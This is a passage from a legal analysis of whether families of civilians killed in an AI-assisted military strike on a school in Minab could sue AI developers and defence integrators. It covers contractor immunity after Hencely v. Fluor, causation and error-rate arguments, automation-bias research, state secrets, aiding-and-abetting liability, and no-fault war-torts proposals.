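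Foreigners are already suing an AI developer under ordinary tort law over deaths abroad. In February 2026 a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then six people at a school. In April the American law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven suits against OpenAI for the families, alleging negligence, wrongful death, product liability, and aiding and abetting (SOFX, *Families sue OpenAI for $1B over Tumbler Ridge school shooting*). OpenAI's staff had allegedly flagged the shooter's account eight months before the shooting and urged senior leaders to alert the police, but the company only closed the account. Further complaints accuse executives of overriding the company's threat specialists, and an OpenAI executive has denied part of that account (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

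Those families have an advantage that victims of a military strike would probably lack, because OpenAI ran the service itself and its employees allegedly knew about one dangerous user. A developer whose model runs on a classified network may know nothing about a particular target.

No foreign civilian appears to have sued an AI or defence-software company in an American court over a military strike. The families of two Trinidadians killed in an American attack on a boat sued the government, not a company, in January, according to GBH's *Families of 2 men killed in boat strike sue Trump administration* (2026). They may have done so because deaths at sea come under maritime statutes with their own waivers of government immunity.

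### The defences before 2026

The oldest defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company built dikes on the Missouri River for the federal government, and the work washed away part of a neighbour's land. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for carrying out work that the government validly authorised, as long as the contractor stays within that authority.

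Many lower courts later treated the *Yearsley* defence as a share of the government's own immunity, so a contractor could appeal immediately if the trial judge denied it. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (February 2026), a case about detainees' labour at an immigration detention centre. A contractor that loses on *Yearsley* must now normally wait until after trial to appeal. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, predicts that this will encourage more suits and give claimants more leverage in settlement talks.

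The second defence protects equipment makers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash off Virginia, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The Marine Corps had ordered a hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court reasoned that the government cannot be sued for choosing a design, and that letting juries punish the manufacturer for the same choice would defeat the purpose. It held that federal law displaces a state design claim if three conditions are met:

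1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Without the duty to warn, a supplier would have a reason to hide what it knew.

The broadest defence grew out of the *Vincennes* case. The relatives in *Koohi* had also sued the companies that built Aegis, the ship's combat system. The Ninth Circuit dismissed those claims along with the ones against the government, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force at. The D.C. Circuit extended the idea to services in *Saleh v. Titan Corp.* (2009), in which Iraqis sued the companies that had supplied interpreters and interrogators to Abu Ghraib. The judges held, two to one with Judge Merrick Garland dissenting, that federal law displaces any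 tort claim arising from a contractor's part in combat activities if the contractor is integrated into them and the military keeps command.

Lawyers call this battlefield preemption. The Fourth Circuit, where many defence contractors have their headquarters, adopted it in 2014 in litigation over burning waste on American bases. Under this rule a contractor could win even if it had disobeyed the military, because the court considered where the harm arose and who was in command, not whose decision had caused it.

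### *Hencely v. Fluor*

On Veterans Day 2016, Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, stopped a man walking towards a race at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The man, Ahmad Nayeb, detonated a suicide vest, killing five people and wounding 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries that left him permanently disabled.

Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, an engineering company that ran logistics there. The Army required Fluor to hire Afghans wherever possible, and the Army itself had cleared Nayeb, knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But its investigators put the main blame on Fluor. Supervisors had let Nayeb take out tools he did not need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb. The rules also required them to escort him off the base after his shift, but they did not, and he went undetected for nearly an hour.

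Hencely sued Fluor in South Carolina for negligent supervision. He lost in the trial court and on appeal in *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* (2024), where the Fourth Circuit applied battlefield preemption even while assuming that Fluor had broken the Army's instructions.

The Supreme Court reversed that result by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a majority that included the three liberal justices, Gorsuch and Barrett, applied the rule that state law gives way only to the Constitution or a federal statute, and no statute covered Fluor. The combat exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act preserves the government's immunity and does not apply to contractors.

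Fluor could not rely on *Boyle* either, because the government in that case had ordered the feature the family sued over. Thomas repeated *Boyle*'s example of a government contract for air conditioners. If the contract specifies only how much they must cool, state law can still require the maker to add a safety device, since the maker can comply with both the contract and the law. Similarly, the Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans but, on Hencely's account, had not told it to leave them unsupervised.

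The remaining argument was that wars are a federal matter and that state tort law cannot apply to them at all. Thomas was willing to assume that the federal interest in battlefield decisions could displace state law, but only where a court can reasonably treat the challenged action as the military's own and where state law conflicts with that action. He took this test from a Second Circuit ruling about an air traffic control contractor.

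Thomas also rejected the claim that the Constitution's war powers alone bar these suits, citing *Little v. Barreme* (1804). In that case, a navy captain had seized a Danish ship on orders during an undeclared naval war with France. The orders exceeded the president's authority, so the captain had to compensate the owner. Thomas did not dwell on the owner's nationality, but the owner was a neutral foreigner who recovered damages for an American act of war.

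Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had been in the *Saleh* majority as an appeals court judge. Alito argued that the Constitution gives the power to wage war to Congress and the president and denies it to the states, so state tort law cannot regulate security on a base in a war zone.

Alito worried about Fluor's plan to blame the Army for clearing Nayeb, a tactic lawyers call trying the "empty chair". A jury would then have to judge the Army's decision, which balanced the risk of an attack against the hope of winning Afghans over. Lawyers might demand secret documents and cross-examine commanders. Under South Carolina law, Fluor might also have to pay all of Hencely's compensation even if the Army shared the blame. Alito thought contractors in the field would begin to weigh orders against what a jury might think years later.

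Alito left open whether Hencely might have a claim under federal tort law instead. After *Cisco*, this Court seems very unlikely to create such a claim for a foreigner, so under the dissent's approach a family from Minab would probably have no claim against a supplier.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (August 2026) concludes that *Hencely* also ended the D.C. Circuit's and Third Circuit's versions of battlefield preemption. It notes that Congress could restore the protection by statute, as it has done for contractors that test atomic weapons. As of early December, no lower court seems to have applied *Hencely*. The Fourth Circuit had no reason to apply it in the Abu Ghraib case because no state-law claims remained.

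### One outdated record, three suppliers

Suppose an American missile destroys a school because a target list wrongly described it as a barracks. The record was ten years old, and the analyst's screen did not show its age. The strength of a lawsuit by a victim's family would depend heavily on which supplier they sued.

In the first case, the developer sold the military the same language model it sells to banks and hospitals, and the model summarised the old record as if it were current. In *Hencely*, the Supreme Court repeated that state law generally still applies when the government bought an off-the-shelf product, or when its specifications did not address the alleged defect. The reason, given in *Boyle*, is that an officer who orders a standard helicopter by model number has shown no particular interest in which way the hatch opens. If no one at the Pentagon specified how the language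 model should treat old information, the developer cannot easily argue that the government chose the flaw.

Few military sales are that simple. In 2025, for example, Anthropic announced models called Claude Gov that refuse less often when they handle classified material. If officials asked for a change like that and it contributed to the error, the developer would have a much better defence. Even if the family defeated the contractor defence, they would still have to win an ordinary tort case, in which the developer would argue that it never offered a general-purpose model as a way to check whether a building was still a barracks.

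An integrator that builds targeting software to military specifications is closer to the helicopter maker. If officials discussed showing each record's date, knew the risk of omitting it, and decided to leave it out to keep the screen clear, *Boyle* protects the integrator. If the contract said only that the software must merge certain data feeds and rank targets within minutes, the missing date resembles the missing safety device on the air conditioner.

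Real contracts will often fall between the two. Software companies work in short cycles, show drafts to users and change the product constantly, so there may be no single moment when the government approved anything. Lower courts applying *Boyle* have generally wanted evidence of a real exchange between the company and the officials, so a signature on a finished design may not be enough. The duty to warn could matter more than the specifications. If an integrator's own tests showed that outdated records were reaching the target list and it did not tell the customer, it would lose the defence however precise the contract was.

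Suppose a company's own staff maintain the target records for the military. Their contract requires them to recheck any record more than a year old, and they skipped this one. A claim against the company would be very nearly Hencely's. But if an officer told them to skip the check to save time, they carried out a military decision, and both *Yearsley* and the reasoning in *Hencely* would protect their employer.

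Claims will be harder to win where no one in the military objected to the contractor's conduct. Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*, written for defence contractors, argues that the Army must to some degree have known and approved of how Fluor was applying the base rules. It advises companies to collect evidence that the government accepted their methods. If they do, claimants in a few years may face better-documented defences than Fluor's.

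### When the military ordered the attack

Hencely was an American injured by an enemy, and he sued over conduct that the Army had condemned. A family from Minab would be suing over an attack that the American military ordered.

A software company would argue that the strike was the military's own act, and that state law punishing the company for how it listed targets would in effect regulate how the United States chooses them. The family would reply that they are challenging a missing date on a screen, which perhaps no officer ever considered, rather than the decision to fire. They would add that their claim does not conflict with federal policy, since the military did not want to hit a school and would have been better served by software that caught the error. That reply is strong if the flaw was hidden or the company had ignored an instruction, but weak if officers knew the records were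 old and went ahead.

*Koohi* is the family's biggest obstacle. It involved Iranian civilians, a mistaken attack and the makers of a combat system, and it still binds federal trial courts in California and the rest of the Ninth Circuit unless a judge decides that *Hencely* has undermined it. There is a good argument that it has, because the *Koohi* judges based the suppliers' protection on the combat exception, which, as the Supreme Court has now stressed, does not cover contractors. But they also reasoned that soldiers owe no duty of care to the people they attack, and a court could keep that reasoning while accepting everything Thomas wrote. The Congressional Research Service's paper does not say whether *Koohi* survives *Hencely*.

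Tort claims failed in the Agent Orange litigation too. The Vietnamese claimants who lost their ATS claims in 2008 had also sued Dow Chemical and the other manufacturers under ordinary tort law. The Second Circuit dismissed those claims under *Boyle*, for the reasons it gave in a companion case brought by American veterans. The government's specifications did not call for dioxin, the poisonous by-product at the centre of the case, but the claims still failed because the military had considered the herbicide's toxicity and kept ordering it.

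*Hencely* leaves this reasoning intact, and it could apply to AI. A military that discovers how often a model makes a certain mistake and renews the contract anyway may have approved the mistake for the purposes of *Boyle*. Repeated, informed orders can mean that a product no longer counts as a stock product. The family would then want to know what the military had learned and when, but those facts would probably be in classified files. The contractor defences do not address the resulting problems of proof.

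### Obstacles that *Hencely* did not remove

Miller & Chevalier notes that contractors can still invoke the political question doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts refuse to decide matters that the Constitution assigns to the elected branches, or for which judges have no workable standard. In *Corrie v. Caterpillar*, the parents of Rachel Corrie, an American protester killed by an Israeli military bulldozer in Gaza in 2003, sued along with several Palestinian families. They brought negligence and wrongful death claims alongside their ATS claims, and the court dismissed them all under the doctrine.

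Because that ruling turned on American funding, it would be a serious obstacle for anyone harmed by a foreign army using software bought with American military aid, but less of an obstacle if the army paid with its own money. Where American forces carried out the attack, the precedents are mixed. In *Koohi* the Ninth Circuit held that the political question doctrine did not prevent a court from awarding damages over a military operation, though the families lost on other grounds.

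Much may depend on the company's defence. In *Harris v. Kellogg Brown & Root* (2013), the parents of a soldier electrocuted in a shower in Iraq sued the company that maintained the building, and the company blamed the Army. The Third Circuit found that whether courts could hear the case depended partly on which state's law applied. If that law made any one wrongdoer pay all the damages, the jury would not have to weigh the Army's share of fault. If it divided damages in proportion to fault, the jury would have to weigh that share, which a court could not allow.

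An American court may apply foreign law to a strike abroad. A federal court follows the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits. South Carolina normally applies the law of the place of injury. For Hencely that would have been Afghan law, although both sides in his case had relied on South Carolina law. Most states instead weigh each place's connections to the parties and the events, which can also lead to foreign law.

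Alito thought this was another reason to dismiss. He noted that Afghanistan's civil code has 2,416 articles but deals with fault, causation and shared liability in a sentence or so each. Thomas was not concerned, because American courts have long decided cases under foreign law and the Defense Department had told contractors in 2008 to research the laws of host countries. Courts have applied Afghan or Iraqi law in several suits against American military contractors.

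For Minab, a court might apply Iranian law. Iran's Civil Liability Act of 1960 makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, so the family would still have a claim. But Iranian law also sets compensation for a death by an official tariff, known as *diya*, and an American company might argue that the family can recover no more than that. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), which concerned a Mexican man killed in a road accident in California, the state's Supreme Court refused to apply a Mexican limit on damages because Mexico had no interest in protecting Californian defendants from claims by Mexican citizens. A family could make the same argument against a company based in San Francisco, although the death occurred in Iran. Local law can also protect contractors. During the occupation of Iraq, the American-led authority exempted them from Iraqi law for acts under their contracts.

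California, Delaware and many other states give relatives two years to sue for wrongful death, so the Minab families would have to file by the end of February 2028. Some states apply the foreign country's deadline if it is shorter. Claimants who could not have discovered a company's role sometimes get longer, but that may not help these families, because journalists reported Maven's use in the campaign within weeks. Many states pause the deadline for injured children until they turn 18, so a child who survived may be able to sue long after the parents' claims have expired.

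Nationality should not bar a claim for now. Under an old rule, a person living in an enemy country cannot use American courts while the war lasts. In *Ex parte Kawato* (1942), the Supreme Court refused to apply the rule to a Japanese fisherman who lived in California, but accepted it for enemies abroad. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 contains a similar bar tied to a war declared by Congress, and Congress has not declared war on Iran. A company might answer that *Koohi* treated undeclared hostilities as war under the combat exception. Even if that argument succeeded, the old rule would only suspend a claim until peace comes.

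A peace agreement could be a bigger obstacle, because governments can waive their citizens' claims. In the 1951 San Francisco treaty, Japan waived its citizens' claims against Allied nationals as well as Allied governments. Meanwhile, American sanctions restrict legal services for people in Iran and payments to them, so the families' lawyers may need a Treasury licence for much of their work.

A negligence claim by the family does not depend on whether software counts as a product, but a strict product liability claim does. Strict liability is valuable because it can make a company pay for a defect without proof that anyone was careless. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law defines a product mainly as tangible property, but lets courts include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way.

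Courts have reached different conclusions on whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind a program that scored defendants' risk for judges deciding on bail, after a man released under that system allegedly killed her son. The Third Circuit held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it provided information and recommendations to a human decision-maker. That reasoning would favor the maker of a decision-support system. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide, treating the app as a product for claims based on defects in its design.

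An older case about aviation charts comes closer to Minab. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), an aircraft hit a mountain in Alaska while its crew was using a chart published by Jeppesen, a commercial mapmaker. Jeppesen argued that it had faithfully reproduced the government's landing procedure and that the procedure was wrong. The Ninth Circuit still upheld the verdict against Jeppesen, because the company had turned the government's data into its own product and sold it to people who would rely on it.

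## How could anyone prove that an AI system contributed to a death?

The chart in *Brocklesby* was published, so a jury could see what it showed the pilots. A family suing over a strike planned with software would have to prove what appeared on a screen inside a classified network, and that it caused a death. This problem affects every damages claim against a supplier, whichever law it relies on.

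### Did the company's wrong make a difference?

American courts split causation into two questions. The factual question is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrong. If not, lawyers call the wrong a but-for cause. The other question, usually called proximate cause, is whether the wrong and the harm are linked closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Courts need this limit because every death has countless but-for causes. For a death in a missile strike, they include the invention of the missile.

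The factual question is whether the death would still have happened if the company had behaved properly, not whether it would have happened without the company's product. If the family complains that the analyst's screen did not show a record's age, they must prove that an analyst who saw the age would probably have stopped the strike. This could be hard to prove for the Minab strike. If CNN's sources are right that officials bypassed repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, the company can argue that they would have ignored a date too. The family would do better to argue that the software should have refused to list the site until someone had rechecked it.

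The company could also argue that its software made no difference because the military's files still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, which would also have misled planners working by hand. The family would reply that planners working more slowly would have looked at a recent photograph. When each of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm on its own, many courts drop the but-for test and ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor.

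Proximate cause often depends on what other people did between the defendant's wrong and the harm. An intervening cause is an event in that period that helps produce the harm, such as a third person's decision. Most intervening causes leave the defendant liable, but a court may treat an extraordinary or unforeseeable one as a superseding cause, which ends the defendant's liability.

### What error rates can prove

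If nobody can find out why a system picked a particular building, a family might turn to statistics. The next two examples use invented figures.

Suppose a military uses a new AI tool to strike 1,000 targets, and 20 of the strikes wrongly hit civilians. With its old methods, 15 strikes on the same targets would have been wrongful, so the tool added five. For a family picked at random from the 20 strikes, the chance that the tool made the difference is 5 in 20, or 25%. A civil claimant must show that the link is more likely than not, which means a chance above 50%. Every family with only this evidence would therefore lose, even though the tool led to five of the wrongful strikes.

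To get past 50%, the tool would have to more than double the number of wrongful strikes, from 15 to at least 31. Courts have used this arithmetic in drug cases. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit required families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk.

The 25% figure is right only if the tool prevented no mistakes, but real software may prevent some old errors while making new ones. If it prevented 10 of the original 15 and caused 15 others, the total would still be 20, but the tool would be responsible for 75% of them. So 25% is the lowest possible share, and a family that could see the file on its own case might be able to show a much higher probability that the tool caused the death. Some states also relax the 50% rule. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington's Supreme Court let a widow sue over a late cancer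 diagnosis that had cut her husband's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. Courts have mostly confined that approach to medical negligence.

Now suppose that the tool is as accurate as the people it replaced, but much faster. With the old methods, the military would have struck 200 targets, and 1.5% of the strikes, or three, would have been wrongful. With the tool, it strikes 1,000 targets at the same error rate, and 15 strikes are wrongful. The tool accounts for 12 of the 15, or 80%, so a family picked at random would meet the civil standard.

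This result assumes that the military would never have reached the other 800 targets without the tool. If it would have struck 400 of them later in the war, the old methods would have produced nine wrongful strikes, the tool would account for only six of the 15, and the share would fall to 40%. In general, the family must show that without the tool the military would have hit fewer than half as many targets. Their case is also weaker if the building was near the top of the list, because it would probably have been among the first 200 anyway. Maven reportedly put the Minab school among the sites recommended for the first day.

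There is some evidence about what the military could have done without such software. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that, with Maven, an Army corps used 20 people to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. A family could cite this as evidence that the software multiplied the number of strikes. The company could answer that the Pentagon has assembled 2,000 people before and could do so again. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) leaves open whether armies without decision-support systems would still pursue widespread targeting as far as human capacity allowed.

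Scale makes causation easier to prove but fault harder to prove. If the tool errs no more often than people do, it is unclear what the company did wrong by making it fast. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a tram that was breaking the speed limit. At a lawful speed the tram would not have been under the tree, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the speeding was not the cause, because it had not made a falling tree any more likely to hit a tram. By the same reasoning, a victim's family would need to show that the company sold a fast tool without enough checks for that speed, and that this raised the error rate, making each strike more dangerous.

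Shereshevsky thinks the main danger is the scale of attacks that such systems make possible. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often attacked less than the law allowed, partly because they could not find enough targets. Shereshevsky compares a human team that identifies 100 targets in a year with a system that generates 50 a day. Much of the extra destruction could be lawful, so a claimant would have no legal wrong to allege. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany have suggested changing the rules, for instance by presuming that a strike planned with such a system is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, but no such rule exists yet.

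### "A human makes the final decision"

Dario Amodei told Bloomberg in a June 2026 interview that Anthropic could not see how the military had used Claude, but he also defended that use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said the use had not broken the company's policies because he thought its principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been obeyed. The Next Web found the two statements hard to reconcile, since a company that does not know how its model was used cannot know whether a human made the final decision.

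The military takes the same position. In a March post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led it, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes.

Amodei was defending a usage policy, but a lawyer could make the same point in court by calling the commander's approval an intervening cause. On its own the argument is weak, because companies sell targeting software so that officers will act on its recommendations, and a court would struggle to call it unforeseeable when one does. Careless checking is also foreseeable, at least where the system produces recommendations faster than people can examine them. The defence is stronger if the officer knew about the specific danger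 and approved the strike anyway, for example after an alert had flagged the record as old.

Families would therefore want evidence that human review of AI recommendations is often nominal. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, warned in June that putting Claude into the system could dilute human judgment, The Next Web reports. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. That rate is little guide to how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work in parallel and may have prepared the list well in advance.

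The research is less helpful to families than the public debate suggests. The largest military experiment found the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of that study, *Black Box Warfare*, in which researchers tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians were at risk. Giving participants more detail about the information removed the difference. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limits. A reader of Schneier's blog also asked whether soldiers behave differently when they know researchers are watching,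 which is a fair concern because no lives are at stake in an experiment.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Across all trials, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9% of the time, against 9% for the comparison group. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in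 about 45% of trials.

An error rate of 8.3% on wrong advice would still matter across thousands of targets. The experiment may also have made independent judgment easier than it is in a real targeting cell. Participants had to reach their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst working through a ranked list sees the machine's answer first. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. Failing to notice that a barracks had become a school is closer to that kind of error.

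Studies outside the military also suggest that automation bias has a modest effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong advice from the AI. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

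Evidence from real operations is disputed. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, a program that identifies suspected militants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think such reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Crootof treats the *Vincennes* shootdown as a classic case of automation bias, but Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

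A family does not have to prove that an officer was biased towards machines. If a screen leaves out the age of a record, even a careful and sceptical officer can approve a strike because that information is missing. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem, in which software narrows the options before a commander knows there was a choice to make. It blames the institution more than the software, which would help a supplier. The Pentagon's own review may provide better evidence than any experiment, if its release confirms what Bloomberg's sources said about staff trusting Maven too much.

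### Evidence on classified networks

The best evidence would be the system's logs, which could show what the analyst saw, what the software recommended and how long the review took. The military holds these logs on classified networks. If Amodei is right about Anthropic's lack of access, the developer could not produce them even if a judge ordered it to. The integrator may know more, but its cleared employees commit a crime if they disclose classified material without permission. A subpoena to the Pentagon is unlikely to help, because under *Touhy v. Ragen* (1951) a department can forbid its employees to hand over official records, and courts usually defer to the department's refusal.

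The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court if disclosing it would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash had asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Court accepted that the report might reveal secret equipment and did not require the trial judge to read it. When relatives obtained the declassified report about fifty years later, they found evidence of poor maintenance and nothing significant about the secret equipment.

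Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, but it often does in suits against companies. In 2007 five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary in the same corporate group as the mapmaker in *Brocklesby*, alleging that it had planned the flights on which the CIA took them abroad to be tortured. The government intervened to claim the privilege, and a federal appeals court dismissed the case, according to the ACLU (2010), which represented the men.

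The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al* (2019) shows how judges apply the state secrets test to targeting. After several air strikes nearly hit Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in Syria, he believed that he was on an American kill list. The acting defence secretary and the director of national intelligence declared that revealing the targeting process would expose sources and help others to avoid attack, according to Midpage's case summary, *Zaidan v. Trump* (2019). The judge had to decide whether disclosure posed a reasonable danger to national security, and then whether the case could continue without the evidence. She could decide the first question without examining the evidence. She dismissed the case. An appeals court later ended it on different grounds, finding that Kareem had not plausibly alleged that the United States was behind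 the strikes.

The state secrets privilege could defeat a family from Minab even if they had enough public evidence to start a case. The company might argue that it needs the secret logs to defend itself, for instance to show that an officer overrode a warning. It is unsettled whether a judge can dismiss a case for that reason without first checking that the defence is valid. The government asked the Supreme Court to decide the point in a case about the FBI's alleged surveillance of Muslims. On 6 April 2026 the Court instead vacated the ruling below and sent the case back to the trial court because of new facts (Law360, *High Court Sends FBI's State Secrets Privilege Case Back To District Court*, 2026). The government had told the justices that an important informant had withdrawn claims that the FBI targeted people for their religion (Bloomberg Government, *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit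 Ruling in State-Secrets Case*).

Outside investigators can establish a lot without secret records. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that an American-made Tomahawk missile had probably hit the school, and satellite images show when the building stopped looking like part of a base. This evidence identifies the weapon and the mistake, but it cannot show what the software did.

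Journalists with inside sources get closer to showing an AI system's role in a death, but a newspaper report is usually hearsay, so a court will not accept it as proof of what its anonymous sources described. It can still help a complaint survive a motion to dismiss and help lawyers work out whom to question. Official documents are more useful. In 2021 the New York Times published more than 1,300 US military assessments of alleged civilian deaths, which it obtained through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. The Abu Ghraib claimants reached a jury partly because the Army had investigated the abuse and many of its findings had become public.

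Some evidence about the product may not be secret. User manuals, sales demonstrations, test results and emails between engineers could show whether the software displayed a record's age and whether anyone at the company had worried about it. A family could demand these from an integrator through ordinary discovery. This is another reason to base a case on a design flaw present on every user's screen rather than on what one analyst did on one day.

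### When does a general service become culpable help?

The family might instead accuse the company of aiding and abetting the military's wrongful act. The leading modern case on this theory is *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act, arguing that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and had not done enough to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

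The Court started from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar's partner was liable for a murder he committed during a break-in. She had not known about the killing beforehand, but for years she had kept the accounts for his stolen goods. Liability under *Halberstam* has three elements:

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware of playing a role in unlawful activity.
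3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

A claimant who has little proof of either the defendant's knowledge or its assistance needs more proof of the other. The Court concluded that a defendant must have participated consciously and culpably in the particular wrong. It did not require knowledge of every detail, and it allowed that someone who assists a criminal enterprise pervasively and deliberately may be liable for everything it does.

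The platforms had done much less than that. They treated the Islamic State like any other user, their algorithms matched content to users regardless of what it contained, and the family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. Justice Clarence Thomas noted the lack of a "concrete nexus" between the companies and the shooting (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*). The Court found that communications services have no duty to cut off customers who misuse them.

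A company that sells a general-purpose model to hospitals and armies on the same terms would have much of this protection. An integrator would have less, because it negotiates its contract with one known customer, adapts the product to that customer's work and often sends engineers to help. That help is clearly substantial. The integrator's ranking software is also meant to choose targets, unlike an algorithm that is indifferent to content, so the product is very closely connected to an attack.

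The family would struggle to prove the other elements, which are that the strike was itself a legal wrong and that the integrator knew it was assisting one. A company that wants to help the military hit barracks has not consciously joined in an attack on a school. That could change if the company kept adjusting the software to speed up its customer's attacks after learning that the customer was repeatedly bombing civilian buildings. Under *Taamneh*, merely failing to cancel the contract would probably not be enough.

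Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in a concurrence that the ruling was narrow in important respects. The ruling also interprets a statute that the Minab families cannot use. But the Court drew its test from ordinary tort principles that many states share, and *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, suggests that the test could apply wherever a statute leaves aiding and abetting undefined. The justices have already extended it to manufacturers. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), they unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels, because knowing that some dealers broke the law and doing little to stop them was not participation.

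### Should states pay without proof of fault?

Rebecca Crootof has proposed avoiding most of these problems by making states pay for the harm. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) applied this idea to autonomous weapons, which might destroy a village or shoot down an airliner without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so that nobody could be guilty of a war crime. *War Torts* (2022) extended it to all civilian harm in armed conflict, including harm from lawful acts, for which international law does not now require states to pay.

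Under this proposal, a claimant from Minab would only need to prove that an American missile killed their child, without knowing what Maven recommended or whether an officer checked it. Crootof argues that states can afford to pay, can spread the cost, and are best placed to prevent the harm. She did not settle every detail. One version would have both an adversarial process that requires fault and a no-fault administrative scheme, and *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) works through possible standards of causation, defences and remedies.

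The law professor Haim Abraham objects that the proposal treats war too much like peace. In peacetime, a company that stages a fireworks display may have to pay for injuries even if it took every care, because it created an unusual danger for people who are normally entitled to safety. In war, the law allows some harm to civilians as a side effect of a proportionate attack. Abraham's *Frameworks for Accountability* argues that a strict rule would contradict this by treating the same death as both permissible and a wrong that requires reparation. He also notes that Crootof left open whether victims could claim directly or only through their governments. If only governments could claim, whether a family received anything would depend on politics.

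Abraham's first objection is weaker if paying compensation does not imply that the state did wrong. Governments routinely compensate people whose land they lawfully take for a road. His second objection is about a real gap, though a treaty could fill it by giving individuals the right to claim compensation.

The effect on behaviour is harder to predict. Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* that liability without fault for incidental injuries would probably upset the existing balance in the law of war. An army that must pay for every civilian death might take more care, or it might treat compensation as the price of an attack. Its opponent might see an advantage in placing fighters among civilians. Shereshevsky sees the same risk in stricter limits on civilian harm.

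International courts have already eased the burden of proof in disputes between states. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for wrongful injuries during its military intervention there. According to Abraham, the court held that it could shift the burden of proof to the side better able to establish a fact and award a single sum without proof of each injury. One judge complained that the figures had been "snatched from thin air". Crootof's scheme would have the same difficulty pricing mass harm.

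The larger obstacle is that no state has to join such a scheme, and the states that bomb most would have the most to lose by joining. Crootof admitted in April that arguing for accountability in the current climate felt like "shouting into the wind". Her proposal would also keep AI companies out of court, since the state would pay. But a government that had paid for a supplier's mistake would have a reason to recover the money under its contract, and it would have the logs that victims lack.

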